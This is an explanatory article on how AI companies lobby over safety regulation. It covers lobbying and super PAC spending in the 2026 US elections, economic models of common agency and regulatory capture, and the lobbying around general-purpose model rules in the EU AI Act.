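# How AI companies lobby over safety regulation and what shapes their positions

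## What AI companies lobby over, and by what means

Companies that build, finance or use artificial intelligence try to influence the laws meant to keep it safe. They meet legislators, spend money on elections, respond to government consultations and supply draft bills. Most of this activity is recent. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that the AI developer Anthropic first registered to lobby the US federal government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also first registered that quarter and spent $120,000. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly spending had passed $2 million.

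Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are at the centre of the disputes. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They lobby over many issues, including safety rules, which are legal duties meant to reduce serious harm from AI models.

### The rules in dispute

Six kinds of duty come up repeatedly. The lightest requires a developer to publish a safety plan that sets out the dangers it tests for, the test results that would concern it and how it would respond. The developer writes the plan itself, so the law mainly adds a penalty for not following it. A testing duty requires the developer or a government body to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. An incident-report duty requires the company to tell an agency by a set deadline when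 something has gone wrong. An audit duty requires outsiders to check whether the company did what it claims. Under liability rules, the company chooses its own precautions but pays when its model causes harm, so the cost depends on accidents that are hard to forecast. The heaviest kind lets officials block a release.

In June 2026, the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did this by imposing export controls, and that Anthropic's models went offline and the company rushed to negotiate. By July, rules on releasing new models were among the industry's main lobbying issues.

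These duties can all go on one scale of strictness, written *x*, from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest rule under consideration). A law that requires only a published plan might sit at 0.2, and a law that requires official permission for each release at 1. The scale is a simplification, because companies may rank the duties differently. For example, a company that fears lawsuits more than delay may find liability harsher than a release permit.

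### Who lobbies

Safety rules apply directly to frontier developers. Two of them, Google and Meta, are also large technology firms that, like Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, have many other interests in Washington. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earns its money from the developers' demand for computing power. Andreessen Horowitz and other investors hold stakes in many young companies, so they have reason to consider how a rule would affect a start-up with few lawyers.

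Companies that buy AI or build it into their products also lobby, though less visibly. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a count for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that the tax-software maker Intuit had 51 lobbyists working on AI issues in 2025, while Walmart and the American Hospital Association had 28 each. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business in general, had 91, more than any technology company. Hospitals and retailers may well be more concerned with who pays when a model they bought fails than with how its developer tested it.

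Safety groups lobby too, usually for stricter rules and with less money. On national-security lobbying, Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* puts the typical budget of a governance-focused organisation in the low six figures, compared with the millions of dollars a year that a major defence firm may report.

### The channels, and what the public can see

In registered lobbying, paid staff or hired firms meet officials and try to persuade them. Election spending influences policy less directly, by helping to decide who the officials will be. In the United States, much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and allied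 groups before the 2026 midterms. Safety groups now spend on races too, as Curi reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

Public comments are written responses to an agency's request for views on a plan or draft rule. Model bills are texts that a company or its allies write for a legislator to introduce. A policy blueprint is a softer version of a model bill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published one in April 2026. Companies and their associations also hire former officials, who know the procedures and the people. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves co-chair the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft, Google and Andreessen Horowitz.

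The duty to disclose differs by channel and by jurisdiction.

| Channel | United States (federal) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Quarterly reports of spending, subjects, and the chambers or agencies contacted | Transparency Register, with yearly costs in broad bands; commissioners, managers and members of Parliament publish meetings |
| Election money | Super PACs name their donors; some nonprofit groups need not | National law governs, and it varies |
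| Public comments | Agencies normally publish them, minus confidential business information | The Commission normally publishes responses to open consultations |
| Model bills | No general duty to name the author | No general duty, though Parliament's lead member on a file must list outside bodies that gave input |
| Hiring of officials | Registered lobbyists list senior government posts they held in the past 20 years | Officials must notify their institution of new jobs for two years after leaving |

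These duties leave wide gaps. A US federal lobbying report names the bill or subject, but not the official lobbied or the amendment the company wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that readers cannot tell from a listed subject whether the company supported or opposed a given provision, and that a declared sum does not prove the company obtained anything. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying do not have to register. Lobbying of state governments is recorded in separate state registers, which is an important gap in the federal reports because much AI safety law is state law.

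Some influence falls outside the definition of lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady cite Rich Glick, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator, whose consulting firm represents the Data Center Coalition in the proceedings of a regional electricity market. The coalition's members include OpenAI and Anthropic. The firm's work in these proceedings does not appear in lobbying data.

### How much they spend

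Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, more than any other large technology firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The companies whose business is mainly AI spent less, but each set its own record. According to their filings, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*). Apple spent $3.1 million, while Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, relaying The Verge). Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) give figures for earlier quarters, which show the trend.

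| Company (millions of dollars) | July–Sept 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 5.99 | 5.9 | Axios, Stan, Gold |
| Apple | 2.5 | – | 3.1 | Axios, UA.News |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.25 | 2.15 | Axios, Stan, Infobae |
| Anthropic | just over 1 | 1.97 | 2.11 | UA.News, Stan, Infobae |
| OpenAI | under 1 | 1.2 | 1.53 | UA.News, Stan, Infobae |

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review of the disclosures by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a total of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, up 23% on the previous quarter. The three companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a tax-law definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying statute's. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain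 why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the filings. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the spring quarter, when the filings came to $4.42 million, so the gap was about $1.7 million in both quarters. A steady gap of that size is consistent with the fees of outside lobbying firms, which file separate reports. If so, POGO counted some money twice, because a company's own total should already include those fees. This explanation is an inference, and the filings are the safer figures.

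Another measure is the number of people lobbying on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady searched lobbying reports filed with the House of Representatives from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers or some variants of these terms. They counted anyone whose reports matched at least once in a year as an AI lobbyist for that year. By this count, the number of AI lobbyists rose from 1,332 in 2022, or 11% of all federal lobbyists, to 3,570 in 2025, or 26%. Nine in ten of the 2025 matches mentioned AI by name. Corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of lobbyist-client pairings. The method misses lobbyists who wrote "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centers, and it counts in full those who raised AI once and spent the rest of the year on other issues.

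Companies' total lobbying spending and number of lobbyists cover many subjects besides safety. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's filing covered a children's online safety bill, chip export controls, an executive order that renames AI "superintelligence", and a bill on who pays for data centers' electricity. OpenAI listed oversight of AI safety and cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, but also copyright. Nvidia listed 6G networks and quantum computing. The reports do not split spending by subject, so a rise in a company's total may have nothing to do with safety rules. *Feeling the Elephant*, by the blogger cainhillier, tried to sort such filings by policy issue and blamed the noise in its result on this bundling of subjects.

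### What a rule is worth to one company

POGO notes that companies' stances on regulation vary and that some favour more oversight. To see why, it helps to write down what a rule of strictness *x* is worth to a company compared with no rule. Call this the company's private valuation, *V*. It has four parts:

*V* = −*C* + *R* + *T* + *wH*

*C* is the company's own cost of complying, in staff, tests and delays. *R* is the effect on the company of the costs that the rule puts on its rivals, and is positive when those costs win the company customers. *T* is the value of legal certainty and public trust. A clear law may reassure buyers and investors, but *T* can be negative if the law is vague. *H* is the monetary value of the harm to other people that the rule prevents, and *w* is the weight the company gives to that harm, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own profit). *C*, *R*, *T* and *H*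 all depend on *x*. The valuation is private because only the company knows it fully. A regulator can estimate the cost of an audit but can hardly observe *w*.

Suppose a rule with *x* = 0.5 requires a published plan and a yearly audit, and prevents $20 million in harm a year. Firm A already tests and documents its models, while Firm B would have to build a compliance department.

| Millions of dollars a year | Firm A | Firm B |
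|---|---|---|
| Own compliance cost (−*C*) | −4 | −9 |
| Effect of rivals' costs (*R*) | +3 | +1 |
| Certainty and trust (*T*) | +2 | +2 |
| Weight on harm to others (*wH*, with *w* = 0.05) | +1 | +1 |
| Private valuation (*V*) | +2 | −5 |

A supports the rule and B opposes it, though both care equally about harm to others. A would gain 1 million from the rule even with *w* = 0, while B would favour it only if *w* were above 0.3, six times the assumed level. A company's position on a safety rule is therefore weak evidence of how much it cares about safety, unless one knows something about the other three terms. The signs of the terms can change again for a chip maker, because the firms that bear the rule's cost are its customers and may buy fewer chips.

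### Payment, information and capture

A company can influence a decision-maker by changing what she gains from a decision or what she believes about it. Suppose a senator thinks a bill is 40% likely to prevent serious harm. A donor who offers to back her campaign if she votes no changes her incentives but not her estimate, which is influence by payment. A developer that shows her test results may raise her estimate to 70% without offering her anything, which is influence by information. Most of the money in lobbying reports goes to salaries and fees for people who present arguments, so it mostly funds influence by information, while election spending is closer to payment. The two mix in practice, since a donation may buy the meeting where the company makes its argument.

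Officials need information from AI companies. In Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argues that governments often lack the expertise to know what to ask, and that rules written without industry's knowledge could fail or do harm. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project agrees that government should collect as much information from companies as it can, but doesn't want them to write the rules that govern them. The two disagree mainly about who should write the rules and whether anyone in government can check what the companies tell it.

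Hauser's worry is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. George Stigler made the classic argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Companies seek regulation because the state can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors, holding back substitutes or fixing prices. Politicians supply it in return for votes and money. The public loses more in total than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little to study the matter, while each company has a great deal at stake. As part of his evidence, Stigler related American states' weight limits for trucks in the 1930s to the strength of the railways and of the farmers and others who relied on trucks.

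Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word "capture", arguing that big business has no need to capture regulations it brought about. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because Stigler's theory already covers rules that an industry sought from the start.

To establish capture, one has to show that a rule is worse for the public than the one officials would otherwise have chosen, and that industry pressure caused the difference. Neither a company's participation in the discussions nor its profit from the rule is enough to show this. In the example above, Firm A earns 1 million dollars a year more under a rule that prevents 20 million in harm and costs the two firms 13 million to obey. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge of AI lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their count shows that corporate lobbyists outnumber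 the others, but not that lobbying blocked regulation. Congress leaves many bills unpassed for other reasons, and the lobbyists in the count did not all want the same thing.

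## Election money in 2025 and 2026: several lobbies and one lawmaker

Election spending is the form of influence closest to payment. AI companies, their executives and their investors first used it on a large scale in the 2026 congressional elections. One network of committees supported lighter rules and another supported stricter ones, and in a few races both spent money over the same seat. Economists use the term common agency when several interest groups each try to influence the same decision-maker. The standard model predicts which policy the decision-maker will choose and how much each group will pay.

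### Three sets of committees

Leading the Future began in August 2025. It took its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars of cryptocurrency money on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a very large fund, spending it against candidates who favour rules the donors oppose, and supporting allies in both parties. Leading the Future spends through two affiliated super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

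The network asks for a single national framework for AI and opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave the network $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, together with their firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million.

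Published totals for the network vary widely. It announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main committee's filing lists only $75.98 million in receipts up to 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). The committee passed $47 million of this to other committees, bought no election advertising in its own name and still held $23.82 million. Adding those transfers to the affiliates' spending would count the same money twice. The announced total may be higher because it includes the nonprofit arm and unpaid pledges. Early reports credited the Brockmans with $50 million, for example, but the New York Times reported in September that they had backed out of giving the second half.

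Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First, in late 2025 to support candidates who want to regulate AI, as Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. The network has a super PAC for each party (Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values) and a nonprofit, Public First Action. It supports transparency requirements for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes preemption, in which a federal law blocks state laws on the same subject. Public First Action had raised $80 million before election day, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

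Meta started its own super PAC, Meta California, in August 2025 to work against state lawmakers it considered unfriendly to AI, and announced a second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, a month later, according to the newsletter Democracy.News. Gold writes that the second committee aims in part to counter state regulation of AI. The counts of federal election spending below exclude both committees.

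### Company money and personal gifts

News reports often call these groups "OpenAI's" or "Anthropic's" super PACs. The donors' records are more complicated.

| Donor | Recipient | Millions of dollars | Whose money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | 25 | Personal | Reuters |
| Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | Leading the Future | 50 | Personal and company, combined | Reuters |
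| Anthropic | Public First Action | 40 | Company | Libnanews |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First network | 1 | Personal | Sledge |
| Meta | Its own committees | – | Company | Gold |

OpenAI said in a blog post that the Brockmans gave personally, not on behalf of the company. Brockman had written in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". But Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to counter Leading the Future, accuses industry leaders of paying lip service to regulation while funding its opponents, Reuters reports. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's global policy chief helped to conceive the network, and that both companies stress their independence from the groups.

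Brockman's $25 million gift is evidence of what he thinks a set of rules is worth, which may differ from what OpenAI's board or its other executives think. It is still some evidence about the company, because Brockman, as its president, presumably does well when the company does. OpenAI's public calls for federal safety rules also contradict the network's aims less than the critics suggest, because someone who wants one mild national law could sincerely hold both positions.

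Anthropic's gifts came from the company, on the condition that Public First Action not use them for elections. Public First Action still gave nearly $10 million to its affiliated super PAC in a single reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It could do this without using Anthropic's money because it has other donors. But the condition may do little to limit the group's total election spending, since Anthropic's gifts can free up other donors' money for elections. Suppose a group has $40 million from other donors and plans to divide it equally between public education and elections. If Anthropic then pays for the education, the group can spend all $40 million on elections.

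### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target as he ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Think Big initially spent $118,350, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. An early advertisement claimed that Bores would put "dysfunctional bureaucrats" in charge of AI and cause New York to lose jobs. It also said groups funded by the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him, a claim that Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found inaccurate.

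Bores was far behind the front-runners at the time, and Weigel (2025) argued in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attack helped his campaign. The attack also brought the other network into the race. The two networks spent $21.3 million, roughly $8.2 million opposing Bores and $13.2 million supporting him, by Sledge's count. Fortune (2026) puts the support at $19 million because it also counts other safety-minded super PACs.

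In June 2026 Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%. The AI groups had spent no significant amount on Lasher. WYSU (2026) reported that he had co-sponsored the same state law but had not attracted the same attacks. After winning, he promised to pursue the AI agenda Bores had run on.

The effect of the $8 million is hard to determine. The governor, the retiring incumbent and former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million on his behalf. The attacks may have caused Bores's four-point loss, or they may have lifted a little-known candidate to second place. Either way, if the purpose was to elect a representative who wanted lighter rules, the spending failed.

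### How common agency works

Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set out the basic theory in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986). Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman applied it to politics in *Protection for Sale* (1994), which explains why some industries win more protection from imports than others. The same reasoning applies to a lawmaker choosing how strict a safety rule should be, on the scale from 0 to 1.

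Each lobby offers the lawmaker a contribution schedule, which states how much support it will give for each level of strictness she might choose. An opponent of regulation offers a lot for a strictness of 0.2, less for 0.5 and nothing for 0.8. The lawmaker weighs the offers against the public's interest, which she also cares about, and chooses a rule. Each lobby then pays what it offered for that rule.

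Bernheim and Whinston concentrate on schedules they call truthful, which rise and fall exactly as the lobby's own valuation does. If a lobby values a rule of 0.5 at $3 million more than a rule of 0.6, it offers $3 million more for it, as long as both offers are above zero. Whatever the other lobbies offer, a lobby can do as well with a truthful schedule as with any other. Schedules of other shapes can also form an equilibrium, sometimes with a different policy, but in a truthful equilibrium the lobbies could not all do better by agreeing on something else.

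When the schedules are truthful, the lawmaker takes the lobbies' valuations into account as if they were her own. She chooses the strictness *x* that maximises

*aW*(*x*) + *V*₁(*x*) + *V*₂(*x*)

where *W* is the welfare of the public, *a* is the weight she gives to it compared with contributions, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two lobbies' private valuations. Policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of public welfare and what the lobbies want. Groups with no lobby count only through *W*.

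As an example, suppose that the best rule for the public is 0.8. One lobby opposes strict rules and wants 0.2. The other supports them and wants 0.7. Everyone's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one they want, and all weights are 1. With squared losses and equal weights, the lawmaker's best choice is the average of the three ideals:

*x* = (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.57

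Without the supporting lobby she would choose the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.50. Without the opposing lobby she would choose 0.75.

These two alternatives determine what each lobby pays. If the opponent stayed away, the rule would be 0.75, and the public and the supporter would lose 0.005 between them. At 0.57 they lose 0.072. The opponent has to make up the difference, 0.067, or the lawmaker would do better by ignoring it. If the supporter stayed away, the rule would be 0.50, and the public and the opponent would together lose 0.180. At 0.57 they lose 0.189, so the supporter pays 0.009. The offers look like this:

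| Strictness chosen | Public's loss | Opponent's offer | Supporter's offer | Lawmaker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 0.75 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| 0.57 | 0.054 | 0.067 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0 | 0.022 |

(Because of rounding, the second row doesn't add up exactly.)

The lawmaker is equally well off with the rule at 0.75, 0.57 or 0.50. If the opponent slightly lowered all its offered payments, she would move the rule to 0.75, where she needs nothing from the opponent. If the supporter did the same, she would move it to 0.50. Neither lobby can pay less and keep the rule at 0.57, and neither has a reason to pay more, so each pays only for the change it causes. The opponent pays more than seven times as much as the supporter because it moves the rule by 0.18, compared with the supporter's 0.07, and squared losses make large moves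 disproportionately expensive.

The supporter in this example wants a weaker rule than the public does. If it were the only lobby, it would pull the rule down from 0.80 to 0.75. It helps the public only because the opponent also lobbies. The real networks may be similar. An opinion piece in The Nation (2026) criticised Public First's affiliate for spending over $1.6 million to protect Valerie Foushee, a sitting member of Congress, against a challenger who had promised to take on the AI lobby.

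### What the lobbies don't know

The basic model assumes that the lobbies know what the lawmaker wants. Usually they can only guess, and this weakens their influence.

Suppose only the opposing lobby is active, and it thinks the lawmaker's ideal rule is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.6. If it knew her ideal was 0.8, it would pay her 0.09 to accept a rule of 0.5. But a lawmaker whose ideal was 0.6 would take the same deal, even though 0.01 would have been enough to persuade her. To limit this overpayment, the lobby does best to offer a choice between 0.04 for a rule of 0.6 and 0.08 for a rule of 0.4. The stricter lawmaker takes the first offer, so the rule is 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the lobby thinks an ideal of 0.6 is twice as likely as 0.8, the offer meant for the stricter lawmaker falls to 0.01 for a rule of 0.7.

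In *Ideological Uncertainty and Lobbying Competition* (2008), David Martimort and Aggey Semenov studied two opposed lobbies facing a lawmaker whose ideal policy could lie anywhere in a range. They found that a lobby may stop giving when it is too unsure of the lawmaker's views and she is likely to be far from its own position. Each lobby then keeps its influence over lawmakers who already lean its way. In some cases neither lobby contributes, and the lawmaker does what she would have done anyway. Martimort and Lars Stole (2024) analysed menu auctions under asymmetric information more generally. When several lobbies face a lawmaker with private preferences, each trims its offers to avoid overpaying and ignores the effect on the others, so the policy no longer maximises the weighted sum.

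Lobbies also have trouble finding out how much their own members value a policy. Perrin Lefebvre and Martimort, in *When Olson Meets Dahl* (2020), assumed that only the member itself knows this. Members then have a reason to understate their interest and let the others pay, which is free riding. Suppose a campaign costs $6 million and two firms each value it at $5 million. If each claims to value it at only $2 million and contributes that much, they raise $4 million and the campaign doesn't happen, although it was worth $10 million to them together. The group then has less influence than its members' combined valuations would suggest.

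The donor records are consistent with this. Andreessen, Horowitz, their firm and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the $75.98 million that Leading the Future's main committee received. Hundreds of other companies would presumably benefit from lighter rules but gave that committee almost nothing. On the other side, one company provided half of Public First Action's money. But American political groups often rely on a few large donors for other reasons, including the donors' personal convictions, and companies that gave to the nonprofit arms may not appear in any public record.

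The networks also seem to be trying to learn candidates' views. Transformer reports that Build American AI sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy. If the answers determine who gets help, the questionnaire would be the closest thing in the record to a contribution schedule, though nobody has published a list of answers and the sums given in return. Leading the Future's choices fit the theory's prediction that lobbies give to like-minded candidates. It supported Andy Barr in Kentucky, who had endorsed a federal law to override state AI rules, and Julia Letlow in Louisiana, whose campaign website opposed "heavy-handed" regulation.

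### Advertisements and threats

The model describes these elections poorly in other ways. In the model, a lobby pays for a decision after the lawmaker makes it, but a super PAC buys advertisements months before any vote, and the money goes to television stations and printers. A super PAC cannot legally coordinate with the candidate, and an open offer of money for a vote would be a bribe. Once elected, the candidate can vote as she likes, and the network can only withhold its help or oppose her at the next election.

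The advertisements rarely mention AI policy. The Los Angeles Times found their text very generic. One praised a Utah Republican by quoting President Trump, and another praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Voters who saw them could hardly have known that AI policy was involved, though the candidates presumably did.

Cases in which both networks support the same politician come closest to common agency. Both backed the Republican Kevin Hern, with about $0.5 million from Leading the Future's side and $0.8 million from Public First's. More often they backed different candidates. In a Florida district, Leading the Future's affiliate spent $310,000 on Jared Moskowitz in the Democratic primary, while Public First's spent nearly $857,000 on Scott Singer in the Republican primary, according to a CNBC count relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional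 elections*. Such spending is a contest over who holds the seat, and neither side gets its money back if it loses. Grossman and Helpman's later paper, *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics* (1996), distinguishes giving to change what politicians do from giving to change who wins.

The Bores race doesn't fit either motive well, since Leading the Future ignored a co-sponsor of the law it objected to. The network's role in the race makes more sense as a threat to other lawmakers. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, as saying the network wanted to scare legislators out of "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. Bores said much the same when he conceded. The network says it seeks out champions for a national framework.

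A lobby can influence a lawmaker without spending money if she believes its threats. In the example with only the opposing lobby, the lobby pays 0.09 to move the rule from 0.8 to 0.5. It could instead threaten to make the lawmaker 0.09 worse off unless she chose 0.5. If she believed the threat and gave in, the rule would be the same and the lobby would pay nothing. The more effective such threats are, the less spending is visible. The $8 million spent on Bores could therefore have served to make later threats believable, and federal filings cannot show how many bills went unwritten as a result. Public First's spending weakens such threats, because a lawmaker who expects $13 million in support has less to fear from an $8 million attack.

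There is little evidence that the threat changed policy. Shortly after the first advertisements, Transformer reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering a weaker version of Bores's bill. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, she later secured one, and Leading the Future supported it while still opposing Bores. But the advertisements did not target Hochul, and companies were also lobbying her directly. The Campaign Legal Center argues more broadly that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". Its evidence is largely what happened after cryptocurrency firms and other industries donated, and the effect of a donation is hard to separate from donors' choice of politicians who already agree with them.

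### Why spending fell after the primaries

The networks spent far less on the general election than on the primaries. Sledge, writing for The Intercept in late October, found that only 5% of their direct spending across the primaries and the general election had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October the two networks had spent about $8.5 million on the general election, roughly a third of it in contested races. For comparison, UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* (2026) gives figures for outside groups of every kind.

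| Millions of dollars | Primaries | General election | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and Public First, to 26 October | 50.7 | 8.5 | Sledge, HR NEWS |
| Leading the Future network, to 20 October | about 26 | about 8 | UA.News |
| Groups for stronger safeguards, to 20 October | 32.1 | 6.9 | UA.News |
| All independent groups, to 24 October | about 800 | 2,300 | UA.News |

CNBC's count, in the second and third rows, includes more safety groups than Sledge's, and its general-election total is nearly $15 million. The fall is large in both counts and reverses the usual pattern, since outside groups as a whole spent about three-quarters of their money on the general election.

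Sledge's explanation is that voters had turned against data centers and feared for their jobs, so the networks came to see their support as a liability in close races. A Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters supports this. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to back a candidate who had help from AI-linked committees, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. However, the pollsters told respondents where the money came from, which the networks' advertisements generally did not disclose.

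Other causes would have reduced the spending even if voters had liked AI. The Bores race accounted for $21.3 million of the primary spending. Without it, spending fell from $29.4 million to $8.5 million, a drop of 71% instead of 83%. The networks had also chosen many seats where one party nearly always wins, so a candidate who wins the primary needs little help in November. In the spring, for example, Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million for candidates in three reliably Republican districts, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Primaries are also cheaper to influence, since the parties' own large committees mostly stay out of them.

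A group that wants allies in both parties has another reason to avoid close general elections, because helping one candidate harms the other's party. Leading the Future had already angered the White House by hiring a Democratic strategist. In October 2025, a person familiar with Trump's thinking called the hire "a slap in the face", according to NBC News.

Safe seats and the Bores race probably explain much of the fall, because both would have caused it even if public opinion hadn't changed. They don't explain why Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into seats where it could hardly affect the result. The group may have wanted to buy goodwill from future members of Congress, or it may have feared a backlash in closer races.

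Late spending in South Carolina suggests that the retreat was not complete. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, put $4.8 million into the state's Senate race in the final weeks. The Republican senator it supported, Darline Graham, lost. If Sledge's count included none of this money, adding it would raise the contested share from 5% to about 12%. The network also had $34 million in cash across its committees in October, by The Intercept's count. Unspent money can still influence the next Congress if members expect the network to use it in 2028.

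### Size and political power

An industry's political power may grow with its size. Luigi Zingales argued in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that large firms with market power can turn money into political influence, then use that influence to protect their market power and make more money. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center, and both are preparing to sell shares to the public.

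In the worked example, the opposing lobby has more at stake as the industry grows. If its losses count double, the rule falls from 0.57 to 0.48. If they count four times as much, it falls to 0.38, although the public wants 0.8 throughout. This is some reason to pass safety rules early, while the industry is small. But a larger industry can also do more harm. If the public's stake and both lobbies' stakes double, the rule stays at 0.57.

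The AI industry could afford to spend much more on elections. The $180 million that the Campaign Legal Center counts from AI companies, executives and investors is less than a hundredth of one percent of the two developers' combined value. One possible reason they don't spend more is that politicians care much more about the public's interest, or about voters, than about contributions. Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi (1999) tested Grossman and Helpman's model on American trade barriers and estimated that the government gave public welfare dozens of times the weight it gave contributions. If the worked example gave the public a weight of 50, the rule would be 0.79, and the two lobbies together would hardly move it. However, trade barriers in the 1980s may be a poor guide to AI policy, and the estimate leaves out threats that worked without any spending.

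Growth has also made both sides richer. Anthropic's $40 million went to the network that wants stricter rules. In the example, the rule is 0.52 if both lobbies' stakes double while the public's stays the same, and 0.48 if only the opponent's doubles.

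## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models: advice from an interested party

In the European Union, AI companies have tried to influence safety rules mainly through what they tell officials. The main example is the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers nearly every kind of AI. While drafting it, officials had to decide how strictly to treat models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The companies that built those models knew the most about them and would also bear much of the cost of any rule. Economists study such advice as cheap talk, meaning claims that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check.

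### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use. A system that screened job applicants or marked exams would be "high-risk", and its provider would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme, because the same model can write poems, summarise contracts or rank job applicants.

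The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then amended the draft. In April 2022, a report for two Parliament committees proposed classifying systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text for human writing. In June, France, which then chaired the Council, proposed exempting a general-purpose system if its provider had ruled out high-risk uses in the instructions. The provider would lose the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse.

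Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels the same month. They were concerned that more systems would become high-risk by default, according to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo (2023) obtained through a freedom-of-information request for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In September 2022 the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the language model it then sold, was not high-risk "by itself", and suggested new wording for several clauses.

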